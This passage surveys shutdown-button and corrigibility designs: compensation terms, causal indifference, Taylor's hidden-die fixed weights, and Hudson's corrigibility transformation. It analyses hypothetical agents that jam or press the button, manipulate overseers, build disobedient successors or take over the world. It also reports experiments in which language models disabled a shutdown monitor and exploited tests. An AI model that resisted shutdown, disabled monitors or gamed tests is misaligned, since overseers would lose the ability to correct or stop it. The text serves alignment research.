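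If heads is good news, the agent has the opposite incentive. If an arm already exists that presses the button on heads, the agent wants to remove it, because with the arm in place, the coin would be certain to land tails given no press. Soares and colleagues regard this incentive as potentially disastrous when humans control the button. U_N is untrusted, and very good news under U_N may be what would make the programmers press the button. An agent that foresaw this would have a reason to change the programmers.

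Soares and colleagues compare the behaviour to evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken. David Lewis criticised that theory for encouraging "an irrational policy of managing the news". As a possible cure, the agent could ask what would happen if the button stayed unpressed, rather than what is likely given that nobody presses it. This could help because an arm has no effect on how a coin would land. The 2015 paper leaves this counterfactual reasoning to future work, and the later fixed-weight design adopts it by replacing conditioning with intervention. Soares and colleagues think it might stop the agent managing the news, but they are less hopeful that it would solve the problem of the machines that don't stop. That problem comes from the agent's compensation for damage to U_S, which seems to them fairly central to the balancing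 technique.

### Comparing worlds with the same news

Armstrong's original rule compares only worlds with the same history up to X. In the example with the coin and the arm, if the toss comes before X, the rule doesn't compare worlds with heads to worlds with tails. If the arm works 99 times out of 100, the agent's compensation after tails depends on the rare worlds in which the coin landed tails and the arm failed. U_N gives those worlds 0, so building the arm is worth 5, the same as watching. If the arm never fails, there are no such worlds, and the agent has to divide zero by zero, as Armstrong feared.

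This doesn't show up in the 2015 model because its agent learns about the coin and the button in a single observation. Soares and colleagues mention in a footnote that an agent with a longer career would need a bonus and a penalty for every partial history. But if a history contains only what the agent has seen, the agent can get around the rule by telling a helper to watch the coin and press the button on tails, then observing nothing until the time when the button could be pressed. All the possible tosses are then in one group, and the arm's advantage returns. With a quantum measurement this wouldn't matter, because no helper could make its result depend on the coin.

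A later note, *Indifference utility functions*, brings a source of randomness back into the button. The press usually changes the agent's utility function from u to v, but with some small probability it fails to. The compensation for a successful change is

C = E(u given a press that fails) − E(v given a press that works).

The agent therefore compares pressed worlds with other pressed worlds. In the coin example, the arm presses only on tails, so a press that fails is still followed by tails and a utility of 0. The compensated value of a press that works is therefore also 0, and the arm is worth 5 again. This result requires the failures to be independent of everything the agent cares about. An agent that could ensure that the button is always pressed, and that the press fails only on heads, would get back to 10 in the same way as before.

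People's reactions to a failed press matter here too. If they would cut the power, u will be low after a failed press, so the agent has a reason to prevent presses. The note's formula doesn't help with the machinery either, because C subtracts the expected value of v, just as the 2015 formula subtracts the expected value of U_S. Whatever happens after a successful change therefore still cancels out of the agent's plans.

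### Three aims and the methods for each

By 2017 several methods were called indifference, and Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) sorted them by purpose in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*. Their running example is a robot at a concert venue. At the door it gives out wristbands that mark people as old enough to drink, and later it serves drinks at the bar. It loses 1 for asking to see someone's ID and 1 if a human checker, who tests one person in a hundred, catches it in a mistake. It earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink it serves to someone without one. People look their age only two times in three. The robot would earn about 0.5 per person by giving wristbands only to those who look old enough, but it earns 0.99 by giving them to everybody, so it gives them to everybody.

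Event-dependent rewards are meant to depend on an event without giving the agent an incentive to manipulate it. One method, the policy counterfactual, replaces the event with a hypothetical one that the agent can't affect. For a robot serving drinks, the reward depends on whether the customer would have a wristband if the robot had checked everybody's ID, rather than on whether the customer has one. This stops the manipulation, but it also takes control away from people, because what they actually do no longer determines the reward. The causal counterfactual is meant to give that control back. The robot earns or loses its drinks reward only in the one case in a hundred where a human checks the ID, and the result of the check decides which. The robot can't influence whether a check takes place or what the customer's real age is. It usually can't tell whether a check has taken place either,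 so it treats every customer as if one had.

An agent has **effective disbelief** in an event if it acts as if the event could never happen. Designers can achieve this by giving the agent the same reward whenever the event happens, whatever else it has done. For example, an agent whose reward is fixed if a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, just like an agent that is certain of tails. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the two behave identically, provided that the agent cannot influence the event's probability. The agent in Theorem 5 also acts as if the press could never happen, but it *can* influence the probability of the press, which lets it benefit from the arm.

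In a **seamless transition**, an agent is meant to maximise one reward, R, up to a certain time and another, R′, from then on, without preparing for the change. To achieve this, the agent receives a corrective reward just after the change, equal to the most it could still have expected under R minus what it now expects under R′. In the concert example, the correction cancels everything the robot could gain at the bar from handing out extra wristbands at the door, so the robot gives wristbands only to people who look old enough and afterwards serves anyone who has one.

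The compensation term falls into this last category, except that with a shutdown button it is uncertain whether and when the change will happen. Armstrong and O'Rourke also note that the correction is unstable. An agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting it from its own code, so it has no incentive to keep the correction. They suggest subtracting only a fraction 1 − ε of the value of R′, so that the agent keeps a small stake in what comes later.

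The same change to the 2015 formula would help with the construction site. The expected utility of a first action becomes

E[U_N | no press; a1] + P(press given a1) × ε × E[U_S | press; a1].

With ε at 0.001 and a 0.5 probability of a press, machines that stop are worth 9.902 and machines that carry on are worth 9.502, so the agent does the extra work. But it is no longer indifferent to the button. If machines that don't stop already exist, a press lowers the agent's utility by 0.996, and the agent would give up almost 0.4 to cut the probability of a press from 0.5 to 0.1. A larger ε makes the agent more careful about its successors but also gives it more reason to interfere with the button. How much either effect matters depends on the scale of U_S, so the programmers again have to tune a number. The agent also has less reason to be careful about its successors as a press becomes less likely,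 so an agent that people have come to trust would take less care than a new one.

### Paying the agent as if it had refused

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, claims to turn nearly any goal into one that leads an agent to let people correct it, without reducing performance. The construction starts by letting the agent refuse any update (a change of goal, including shutdown) without penalty, an ability the other designs are meant to withhold. An agent that can refuse without penalty has no reason to use resources to stop people from asking.

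Next, the agent predicts how well each action would do under its original goal *if it refused all updates*, and receives that prediction as its reward whether it refuses or not. A small bonus, δ, for choosing to accept updates breaks the tie. The agent is also myopic, meaning that it picks the action with the highest immediate reward and ignores later rewards, although the prediction that makes up most of that immediate reward covers the long term. In the running example, with δ at 0.5, leaving the button alone is worth 10 if the agent refuses updates and 10.5 if it accepts them, while interfering is worth 9 if it refuses and 9.5 if it accepts. So it leaves the button alone and accepts. Because it gets δ for being willing to accept, whether or not a request arrives, it has no reason to provoke one.

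This is an unusual compensation design. An agent that accepts shutdown gets credit for what it would have achieved by continuing, which is the bonus in the 2015 formula under a different condition. The design has no penalty term because the reward never includes the value of events after an update, so there is nothing to cancel.

Under the changed condition, the agent gains nothing by using the arm to link the button press to bad news. If it builds the arm and the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button. But the prediction assumes that the agent refuses to shut down, and an agent that carries on after tails gets 0. Building the arm is therefore worth 5, the same as watching, or less if building it uses any resources.

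A small gain from getting rid of the button is still a problem. If melting it down raises the task's worth to 10.1, the prediction for that action is 10.1, and the agent melts the button. Hudson acknowledges in a footnote that the design does not discourage blocking updates when doing so loses the agent no utility, and advises building the channels so that disrupting them always loses it at least a little, as in the favourable case of Carey's game.

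In Hudson's experiments, agents with this design usually accepted shutdown requests. Small neural networks had to cross a grid to reach a goal, passing a tile that sent an authorised shutdown signal nine times in ten. Networks trained on the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89 per cent of runs, about as often as a signal came, while none of the four comparison methods reached 10 per cent. Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and warned them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed a plan to do so. When the instructions said only to pass the tests and mentioned that the monitor could be disabled, the models disabled it 73 per cent of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal, they disabled it 1 per cent of the time. They still exploited the tests in about nine cases out of ten, as expected,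 because the method changes only the response to shutdown and leaves the original goal alone.

None of these agents had the chance to build another agent. When an agent does, the basic design does no better than the 2015 formula. It predicts the value of a world in which the agent refuses every update, and in that world machines that ignore the button cause no loss. Hudson therefore adds a separate penalty for any action that creates an agent without the same property. The penalty is larger than the whole range of values the agent could otherwise achieve, so a saving of 0.1 could never outweigh it. But it applies only to actions on a list supplied by the designers. Hudson leaves a full definition of such actions to others and suggests, as an approximation for the near future, listing those that train a neural network on a goal that resists correction. Creating the software on the construction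 site would not be on that list if it involved no training. Elsewhere in the paper, Hudson argues against penalising each way of blocking a shutdown signal separately, because designers can't specify them all and an AI may notice some they missed. The same objection applies to a list of ways to build a disobedient machine.

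## Planning for both button states with fixed weights

An agent with a compensation term plans as if nobody will press the button, so it takes no trouble to make the machines on its construction site stop when somebody does. A natural remedy is to have the agent plan for both cases and give each a weight that nothing it does can change. In the simplest version, which Arbital calls naive utility mixing, the unpressed button has a weight of 0.75 and the pressed button a weight of 0.25:

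EU(a) = 0.75 × E[U_N | no press; a] + 0.25 × E[U_S | press; a].

U_S has no minus sign here, so harm after a press lowers a plan's value. On the construction site, software that stops the machines is worth 0.75 × 9.9 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.425, and software that ignores the button is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 996 = −241.5, so the agent does the extra work to make the machines stop. The probability of a press doesn't appear in the formula, so the agent has nothing to gain by changing it.

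### The button as a way to change one's luck

The agent can still choose which events coincide with a press. In Arbital's example, an asteroid has a 99 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. Suppose U_N is 10 if the asteroid misses and 0 if it hits, while U_S gives 4 for shutting down in either case. If the agent waits, its expected U_N is 0.1, so with weights of 0.75 on U_N and 0.25 on U_S, its overall expected utility is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.075.

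Now the agent seizes the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid strikes. In every world where the button stays up, the asteroid has missed, so the plan scores 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5. The asteroid is as likely to hit as before, but the agent acts as if it had cut the risk to 25 per cent. In the same way, it could buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and act as if it had a 75 per cent chance of winning. Arbital calls a button used like this an "outcome pump" or "improbability drive". The trick with the coin and the arm worked the same way, except that the agent treated good luck as certain instead of giving it a weight of 0.75.

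An agent with a plain switch might also press the button as the asteroid approached, but it would do so to make a press more probable. The agent with fixed weights treats the probability of a press as settled and tries to change the probability of the asteroid instead.

The trick also works without a disaster. Suppose an agent receives a whole number of units of material from 1 to 10, with every amount equally likely. U_N counts paperclips, U_S counts staples, and each has a weight of 0.5. An agent that leaves the button alone has an expected score of 5.5. If it presses the button only when it receives 10 units, it makes 10 staples when it presses and an average of 5 paperclips when it doesn't. That plan scores 7.5, though the agent receives no more material on average.

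### Looking for a stable action

The weights of 0.75 and 0.25 are also unrelated to the actual probability of a press. The researchers Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered a rule that would connect the two. Under this rule, the agent treats the probability of a press as fixed while it compares actions, but the fixed value must be the true probability given the action it chooses. An action that meets this condition is stable.

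With ordinary conditioning, there may be no stable action. Suppose both utility functions count an asteroid strike as equally bad, so that the agent simply wants to make a strike less probable. It can leave the button alone, press it if the asteroid strikes, or press it if the asteroid misses. Leaving it alone always means a 99 per cent chance of a strike. For the other two plans, the agent's reckoning depends on the probability of a press that it takes as fixed:

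| Assumed chance of a press | Strike, if it presses on a hit | Strike, if it presses on a miss | Plan it chooses | True chance of a press under that plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **10%** | 90% | Press on a hit | 99% |
| 99% | 99% | **1%** | Press on a miss | 1% |
| 1% | **1%** | 99% | Press on a hit | 99% |

The agent never settles on a plan. This result depends on U_S penalising the strike. If only U_N penalised it, pressing on a hit would look best whatever chance of a press the agent assumed, and this plan, which is the outcome pump, would be stable at 99 per cent.

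### Setting the button from outside

Both failures arise because the agent treats the button's state as evidence about other things. A falling barometer is evidence that a storm is coming, but someone who pushes the needle down by hand learns nothing about the weather. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(·) for setting a variable directly in this way. In the formal definition that *Human Control* uses, do(V = v) replaces the rule that normally determines the variable V with the constant v and leaves every other rule in the model unchanged.

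The mixed formula then becomes

EU(a) = 0.75 × E[U_N | do(no press); a] + 0.25 × E[U_S | do(press); a].

The agent works out the first term by imagining that something holds the button up, whatever it has committed to do. The asteroid still has a 99 per cent chance of striking in that world, so the commitment scores 1.075, the same as waiting. The agent with the paperclips and staples expects 5.5 units of material whether it sets the button up or down. The agent no longer gains anything by connecting the button to the news.

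*Human Control* calls this design causal indifference and attributes it to Taylor. It classifies the design as a path-specific objective, in which designers stop the agent from optimising along one chosen path from its decisions to its score. Here the path runs from the agent's first action to the human's instruction.

### Ignoring what happens through one channel

*Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, a 2016 forum post by Taylor, formalises Olah's more general idea of an agent that pursues some quantity but disregards any influence it has through a chosen variable. For example, an AI might try to increase its reward signal while ignoring that it could rewrite the program that calculates the signal.

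The rule is the stable-action rule with do(·) in place of conditioning, and it allows the agent to choose at random. The agent's actual policy determines how likely each button state is. That policy is optimal if no other policy would score higher with those probabilities held fixed.

Taylor tries this out on a small game with four actions. U_N counts paperclips, and U_S rewards an early shutdown:

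| Action | Does the button go down? | Utility with the button up | Utility with the button down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes, people press it | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 |

If the agent shuts down at once, the button stays up, and with the button up it would have done better to make ten paperclips. If it makes ten paperclips, people press the button, and with the button down it would have done better to shut down at once. In either button state, one of these two actions does better than both of the others. So no single action is stable, but a coin toss between shutting down and making ten paperclips is. The coin toss gives the button an even chance of going down, and both actions then score 5, compared with 4.5 for destroying the button and 2.5 for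 pressing it. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a stable mixture always exists.

The agent can't actually get the score of 5, which was calculated as if the button were independent of the action. It gets 0 either way. If it shuts down, the button is up and there are no paperclips, and if it makes paperclips, the button is down. It could have scored 9 by destroying the button. An agent that truly ignores a channel has to give up utility like this, which is what the designers want.

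Finding a stable mixture can be hard even in small games. Taylor extends the game to ten steps, with people pressing the button if the agent has made eight paperclips by the eighth step. With the button up, utility is the number of paperclips, and with the button down it is the number of steps the agent spends switched off. Taylor proposes tossing a coin between making seven paperclips and making eight, for an expected utility of 5, and says that no policy does better when the chance of a press is 50%. But an agent could make eight paperclips, then make two more if the button is up or switch off for the last two steps if it is down, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. In one stable mixture, the agent has a 5/9 probability of making paperclips until the button is pressed and a 4/9 probability of shutting down at the start.

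Armstrong's variant, in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, needs no such search. The agent takes the button's probabilities from a background distribution over actions, which it doesn't try to improve, and then chooses its real action as if that action did not affect the button. Olah and Taylor require the background distribution to match the distribution of the agent's real actions, while Armstrong lets them differ. The agent always has a best action under Armstrong's variant, but someone has to choose the background distribution. Armstrong concedes that there may be no natural choice.

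Replies to the note describe ways this can fail. If the background policy is to act at random, people would probably have no reason to press the button, so the agent would be confident that it won't be pressed and would put no resources into checking. The agent could instead update the button's probabilities as evidence comes in, so that it started watching the button after doing something alarming. But then it might want to rewrite itself to freeze the weights at their current values, because an agent that treats the button as independent of its actions sees no reason to let later evidence about those actions change the weights. A reply written three years later adds that the lottery trick works against Armstrong's formula, which fixes the button's probabilities but still conditions on its state.

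### The hidden die

Taylor's fixed-weight design avoids the search by making the weights constant. It also turns do(·) from an operation in the agent's reasoning into an event in the world. The button can go down only at one moment, t. A hidden three-sided die, X, decides whether a concealed mechanism takes control of it:

| Result of the die | Probability | What happens to the button | What the agent's utility is |
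|---|---|---|---|
| a | ε | The mechanism holds it up | q × U_N |
| b | ε | The mechanism pushes it down | (1 − q) × U_S |
| Blank | 1 − 2ε | It responds to physical force as usual | 0 |

Here ε is a very small number, such as one in a million, and q is a constant between 0 and 1. The agent can see whether the button goes down, but it can't see the die. Its utility function is

U = q[X = a]U_N + (1 − q)[X = b]U_S,

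where a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false.

Let π be a complete plan, including how the agent will respond to the button. The expected utility of π is the sum over the three results of the die:

E[U | π] = ε × q × E[U_N | X = a; π] + ε × (1 − q) × E[U_S | X = b; π] + (1 − 2ε) × 0.

The agent can't load the die, so ε is the same for every plan. The die also has no causes in common with anything else, and it affects the world only through the button. Learning that X = a therefore tells the agent nothing about asteroids, coins or people's intentions. It differs from an ordinary world only in that something is holding the button up, which is what do(no press) means. So

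E[U | π] = ε × (q × E[U_N | do(no press); π] + (1 − q) × E[U_S | do(press); π]).

The factor ε shrinks every plan's score by the same proportion, so it doesn't change which plan the agent chooses. Removing it leaves the mixed formula with do(·), with weights q and 1 − q.

Suppose the agent pushes the button, jams it, or frightens people away from it. If the die is blank, this may well change the button's state, but the agent's utility is 0 there in any case. If the die shows a or b, the mechanism overrides any force on the button. Nothing the agent does to the probability of a press can change its score. In the running example, where the task is worth 10, shutdown is worth 4 and interference costs 1 under U_N, the scores at q = 0.5 (leaving out ε) are:

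| First action | Plain switch | Hidden die |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 7 | **7** |
| Block the button | **8.5** | 6.5 |
| Have it pressed | 4.5 | 6.5 |

If shutdown is worth 14 instead of 4, every score in the last column rises by 5, and leaving the button alone stays ahead by 0.5. If good luck raises the task's worth to 30, the gap is still 0.5.

The agent with a compensation term would melt the button down for parts if that made its task worth 10.1. With the die, a melted button can't go down when X = b, so the agent couldn't tell that it should shut down. If U_S gives 0 for carrying on after a press, melting the button and continuing with the task scores only 0.5 × 10.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.05, so the agent keeps the button. It would still remove the part that people push if this gained it 0.1 and left the hidden mechanism working, because human pressure on the button matters only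 when the die is blank.

### After the button's moment

Once t has passed, the agent knows whether the button went down. If it stayed up, the die can't have come up b, so [X = b] is 0 in every world still possible. Only the first half of the utility function remains, so the agent maximises U_N. Likewise, if the button went down, the die can't have come up a, so the agent maximises U_S.

The agent is nearly always acting for the sake of a very improbable world. Say ε is one in a million and, with a blank die, people press the button half the time. When the agent sees the button up, the probability that X = a is

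ε / (ε + (1 − 2ε) × 0.5),

or about two in a million. In all the other worlds its utility is 0 whatever it does. But no later action can change those two chances in a million, so they multiply every option by the same number. The agent works as hard for U_N as it would if it were sure that X = a.

Armstrong and O'Rourke prove a general version of this result, in which two rare events stand in for the two states of the button. In their concert example, the one-in-a-hundred human ID check serves as the die. The agent must be unable to influence either rare event, and each event must be no more probable than the state it stands for, whichever policy the agent follows. The agent must also never be certain that neither event has happened. If it could inspect the mechanism and learn that the die was blank, all its actions would be worth 0, and its utility function would give it no reason to choose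 one over another. The mechanism must therefore stay hidden from the agent, which may be much better at finding things out than the people who hid it.

The agent's plans also stay consistent over time. A plan consists of what the agent does before t, what it does if the button stays up, which affects only the U_N term, and what it does if the button goes down, which affects only the U_S term. So the best plan at the start already includes maximising U_N in one case and U_S in the other, which is what the agent will want to do then. Before t, nothing the agent can observe depends on the die, so no evidence shifts the balance between a and b. The weights stay at q and 1 − q even if the programmers begin to look worried. The agent therefore has no reason to restrict its later choices, unlike the version of Armstrong's agent that keeps updating its weights.

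### What the die adds to do(·)

A bare do(·) would give the same plans before t, but Arbital objects that fixing one probability by hand is an ad hoc exception to the usual way of calculating expected utility, and could interfere with updating on evidence or with consistency over time. The die avoids this exception because U is an ordinary utility function that gives a number to every possible world, and the result of the die is one of the facts about each world. The agent uses true probabilities throughout and updates them in the normal way. If it rewrites its own code, it has the usual reason to produce code that maximises U.

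The die also determines what it means to set the button. In a model on paper, do(no press) could keep the physical button from going down, or it could change only the signal the agent uses to detect a press. An agent might behave differently under each intervention. Taylor's mechanism acts on the physical button, so the agent and anything it builds can refer to the same event.

If the designers build a real mechanism, with probability ε the button will fail when people need it, and with probability ε it will go off by itself. They can make ε tiny because the agent's choices don't depend on its size. But the agent's choices are affected by its giving no weight to worlds with a blank die, where almost all the real probability lies. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this effective disbelief in a blank die. It also causes the bad bets and the interest in preventing human resistance that Taylor identified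 in the design.

### Choosing q

Taylor sets q at one half but notes that other values turn the formula into other designs. When q is very close to 1, the agent plans almost entirely for an unpressed button, which makes it a variant of utility indifference. The old failure at the construction site then returns. Making the machines stop costs 0.1 under U_N and avoids a loss of 1,000 under U_S, so the agent does the extra work only if

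(1 − q) × 1,000 > q × 0.1,

which means q must be below about 0.9999. At one half, the agent takes the precaution by an enormous margin. Setting q to exactly 1 would be worse still. U_S would have no weight at all, and after a press the agent would have no reason to shut down.

Alternatively, the designers can set 1 − q to the actual probability of a press. The agent's plan depends on q, and the probability of a press depends on the plan, so they have to find a q that leads to a plan under which people press the button with probability 1 − q. This is Olah and Taylor's rule again, and it still requires random choices. In the game with four actions, the only such q is one half. If the designers instead fix q at 0.6, making ten paperclips scores 6 and shutting down scores 4, so the agent makes the paperclips, even though people are then certain to press the button.

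A constant q keeps the agent careful even when people trust it and rarely press the button. If the weights matched the real probability of a press, and people pressed the button less than about once in ten thousand times, the agent at the construction site would go back to writing software that ignores the button. Matching the weights to reality does sound more principled, and it would stop an agent from preparing elaborately for a press that will almost never come.

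### Weights and scales

A value of one half doesn't mean that the agent cares equally about both cases. Multiplying U_S by ten changes nothing about which outcomes it prefers, but the agent now maximises

0.5 × U_N + 0.5 × 10 × U_S = 5.5 × (1/11 × U_N + 10/11 × U_S),

so it behaves as if q were 1/11 and U_S had its original scale. In general, multiplying U_S by c has the same effect as replacing q with q / (q + c(1 − q)).

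Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014), in *Loudness*, describe the same problem in an agent that doesn't know which of several sets of preferences it should follow. They rescale each utility function to run from 0 to 1, then combine its probability and original scale into a single number, its loudness. Probability and scale affect the agent's choices only through this number. In the construction example, suppose U_N runs from 0 to 10 and U_S from −996 to 4. With q at one half, the loudness of U_S is 1,000 / 1,010, or about 0.99, so the two functions are far from equally weighted.

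Setting 1 − q to the true probability of a press doesn't solve this problem. Fallenstein and Stiennon point out that even when the probabilities are not arbitrary, arbitrary scales still make the loudness arbitrary. Rescaling every function to run from 0 to 1 is only one convention, and another would give different numbers.

*Human Control* uses a version of the design that adds the two terms without separate weights. It sets U_S to −k if the agent fails to shut down and 0 if it succeeds, so k contains all the information in q. The paper proves that a large enough k makes the agent obey, provided that at least one obedient plan exists. Its corresponding result for the compensation term needs a stronger condition, which is that every first action that does best under U_N must leave shutdown possible. Both results also assume that an agent with no incentive to influence the human will leave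 the human able to tell when to ask for shutdown.

The programmers therefore still have a number to tune, as they did with the plain switch, but getting it wrong no longer gives the agent a reason to interfere with the button. Adding a constant to U_S does not change the agent's choices, and a badly chosen scale only changes how much the agent will give up under one function to do better under the other.

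That can still matter a great deal, because the same number applies to decisions of every size. Suppose the agent decides it must take over the world to save it, and starts building an army of helpers. Making the helpers obey the button would lower its expected U_N by 2,000, while their disobedience would lower U_S by 1,000. At q = 0.5 the agent leaves the obedience out, in a case where people would badly need the button. The programmers could multiply U_S by ten, but the agent would then neglect ordinary work to make minor preparations for shutdown. It would be better to write U_S so that a disobedient army lowers it far more than a disobedient crane does.

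## Gathering resources and delaying decisions before the button's moment

Until t, an agent with fixed weights maximises the weighted average of U_N and U_S. Taylor predicted that it would spend this time acquiring resources and put off important decisions until it had seen whether the button was pressed. She attributed both effects to the value of information but didn't work out their strength, which depends on q, how much the agent loses by waiting, and what U_S rewards.

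### Why information is worth waiting for

The value of information is how much more an agent can expect to achieve by learning a fact before it decides. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never has a negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds earlier versions of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

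Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, sets out the theorem for an agent that can learn one of several possible results, e, before it picks an action, a:

Σ P(e) × max E[U given a; e] ≥ max E[U given a].

On the left, the agent learns the result and then takes the best action for it. On the right, it chooses one action straight away. For the fixed-weight agent there are two possible results, button up and button down, and q and 1 − q take the place of the probabilities. Write U_N(a) for the U_N score it expects from an action with the button held up, and U_S(a) for the U_S score it expects with the button held down. Then

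choosing now = max (q × U_N(a) + (1 − q) × U_S(a))

choosing after t = q × max U_N(a) + (1 − q) × max U_S(a).

The second line can't be lower than the first. If the agent loses nothing by waiting, the action that looks best now will still be available after t, whether or not the button is pressed, and another action may be better in one of the two cases. Skyrms proves this in general form in *The Value of Knowledge* and notes that the gain is zero when either the agent would do the same thing whatever it learned or it is already certain what it will learn.

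The information must be free in the sense that getting it doesn't change what the agent can do afterwards. Skyrms illustrates a violation with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry for later. He lights it to check that it is dry, which uses it up.

Good's theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, which Soares and colleagues compared with how the compensated agent manages the news. Skyrms shows this with a version of Newcomb's problem. One box visibly contains $1,000, and a closed box contains $1,000,000 if an accurate predictor expected the chooser to take only the closed one. A follower of evidential decision theory turns down a free look inside, because after looking they would take both boxes whatever they saw, and taking both is a sign that the closed box is empty. Taylor's die avoids this difficulty because it shares no causes with the agent's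 choices. A decision to wait is therefore no sign of whether the button will be pressed.

### A robot that asks first

Another proposal for off-switches rests on the same theorem. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing how good its action would be for her. It can act at once, or it can propose the action and let her switch it off. Neth retells an example of Russell's in which Rob, an AI assistant, considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

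Suppose Rob is more confident and puts the range at −10 to 90. Booking outright is now worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so Rob still asks, but gains only 0.5 by doing so. The incentive to keep the off-switch shrinks as the robot becomes surer that its action is good.

The fixed-weight agent does not learn to do without the button, as Rob can learn to do without Alice's answer. Rob uses the answer to find out how well the hotel scores by a standard Rob already has, and could learn this in other ways. The button instead determines which of two standards the fixed-weight agent uses. The agent's weights stay fixed until t, so it is as uncertain about the button on the last day as on the first.

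### How long the agent will hold off

The numbers from here on are invented for illustration. An agent runs heavy machinery on a remote site and has one load of fuel. It can use the fuel to finish the task, worth 10 under U_N, or to take down the cranes and shut down safely, worth 10 under U_S, but not both. If it uses the fuel for the wrong one, it gets 0. The agent can also leave the fuel in the tank until t, but some will leak away, which lowers the final score by c in either case.

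| Decision | Button up | Button down | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to the task | 10 | 0 | 10q |
| Commit to shutdown | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − q) |
| Wait until t | 10 − c | 10 − c | 10 − c |

The better of the two commitments is worth 10 × max(q, 1 − q). The agent therefore waits if

c < 10 × min(q, 1 − q).

The right-hand side is the value of information, which is 5 when q is 0.5 and 1 when q is 0.9. When q is 1, it is 0, so the agent burns the fuel immediately, no matter how slowly it leaks.

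This last case explains why an agent with a compensation term, which plans as if nobody will press the button, never waits. If somebody does press it, the agent will want to shut down safely but will have no fuel left to do so.

An agent with a plain switch could either wait or commit to the task and jam the button, which makes the commitment less likely to turn out wrong. If jamming has no other downside and cuts the probability of a press to 0.1, the second option is worth 9, which beats waiting whenever c is above 1. With fixed weights, committing to the task is worth 10q whether or not the button is jammed, so the agent can't use jamming as a substitute for finding out whether the button will be pressed.

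Waiting is even more attractive if the leak makes the task less valuable but leaves enough fuel for a safe shutdown. Waiting is then worth 10 − qc. At q = 0.5 the agent waits as long as c is below 10, so it would accept losing nearly all of the task's value to avoid committing too soon. At q = 0.9 it waits only if c is below about 1.1.

### Which decisions count as important

Taylor's prediction covers only important decisions, and the same calculation gives the word an exact meaning. Suppose that U_N recommends one option and U_S another. Taking the wrong option loses N if the button stays up and S if it goes down. The value of information is then

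min(q × N, (1 − q) × S).

If either mistake in choosing between two suppliers loses 0.2, then at equal weights a delay is justified only if it loses at most 0.1. The agent makes routine decisions like this immediately and keeps working throughout the period before t.

Because the formula takes the smaller of two numbers, the agent postpones a decision only if it makes a large difference under *both* utility functions. Suppose the agent can flood a valley to generate power, which is worth 1,000 under U_N. People would regard the flood as momentous and irreversible, but it loses only 0.2 under U_S. The value of information is therefore 0.1, and the agent floods the valley without waiting for the button. If U_S rewards only the agent's being switched off, many of the decisions people would like it to postpone also make little difference under U_S.

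### Option value

Economists have studied the same reasoning in decisions about wilderness. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop land when the future benefits are uncertain and development can't be undone. A planner who compares only the expected benefits of preserving a valley and flooding it for a reservoir overlooks the chance to learn more before deciding. Arrow and Fisher called the extra value of preserving the land quasi-option value. The OECD defines this as the value of the information gained by delaying a commitment to an irreversible action. It arises only if there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

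The load of fuel meets all three conditions. The agent doesn't know which utility function will apply, it can't recover fuel once it's burned, and it will find out which function applies at t, when the button is either pressed or not. If it could replace the fuel without giving anything up, it would start the task right away.

In Arrow and Fisher's model, the information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. Hanemann (1985) calls this independent learning in *Quasi-Option Value*. Taylor's design fits this description unusually well, since the agent learns nothing about the hidden die by starting work early.

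Option value and the value of information are related but distinct. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that the value of information in the whole decision problem bounds option value. Some of his conclusions change if the land can be partly developed. The agent may also have an intermediate option. Suppose half a load of fuel is enough for the most valuable part of either job, worth 7. By splitting the fuel, the agent secures 7 whether or not the button is pressed. At equal weights it now waits only if c is below 3, rather than below 5, so an agent that can hedge leaves less undecided at t.

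### Which resources the agent gathers

Like Omohundro's chess robot, an agent that maximised U_N alone would gather resources. The fixed weights affect which resources the agent prefers and how long it keeps them before using them.

Suppose the agent can buy either a general-purpose truck, worth 8 under both functions, or a set of moulds that fit only this task, worth 10 under U_N and nothing under U_S. They cost the same, and the moulds are worth 10q to the agent, so it buys the truck if q is below 0.8. At equal weights, the moulds are worth only 5. The OECD uses the term "dedicated investment" for capital like the moulds, which has one specific use and can't readily be converted to another. Before t, the fixed-weight agent will tend to avoid such purchases in favour of money, fuel and computing power.

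Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) reach a more general version of this result in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, while trying to reduce the side effects of agents with imperfectly specified goals. In their setting, the agent works towards a stand-in goal and learns its true objective only at a later step. The best policy balances reward under the stand-in against the ability to achieve a range of future tasks. Taylor's agent faces a special case of this problem with just two possible future tasks.

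Turner and colleagues offer this trade-off as a way to limit side effects, whereas Taylor derives a drive to acquire resources from much the same incentive. A carpenter who might make either chairs or boats tomorrow has a reason to leave the workshop tidy tonight and also to take over the workshop next door, because both increase what the carpenter will be able to do. The penalties in an agent's utility functions have to determine which of these it chooses, since the incentive alone doesn't.

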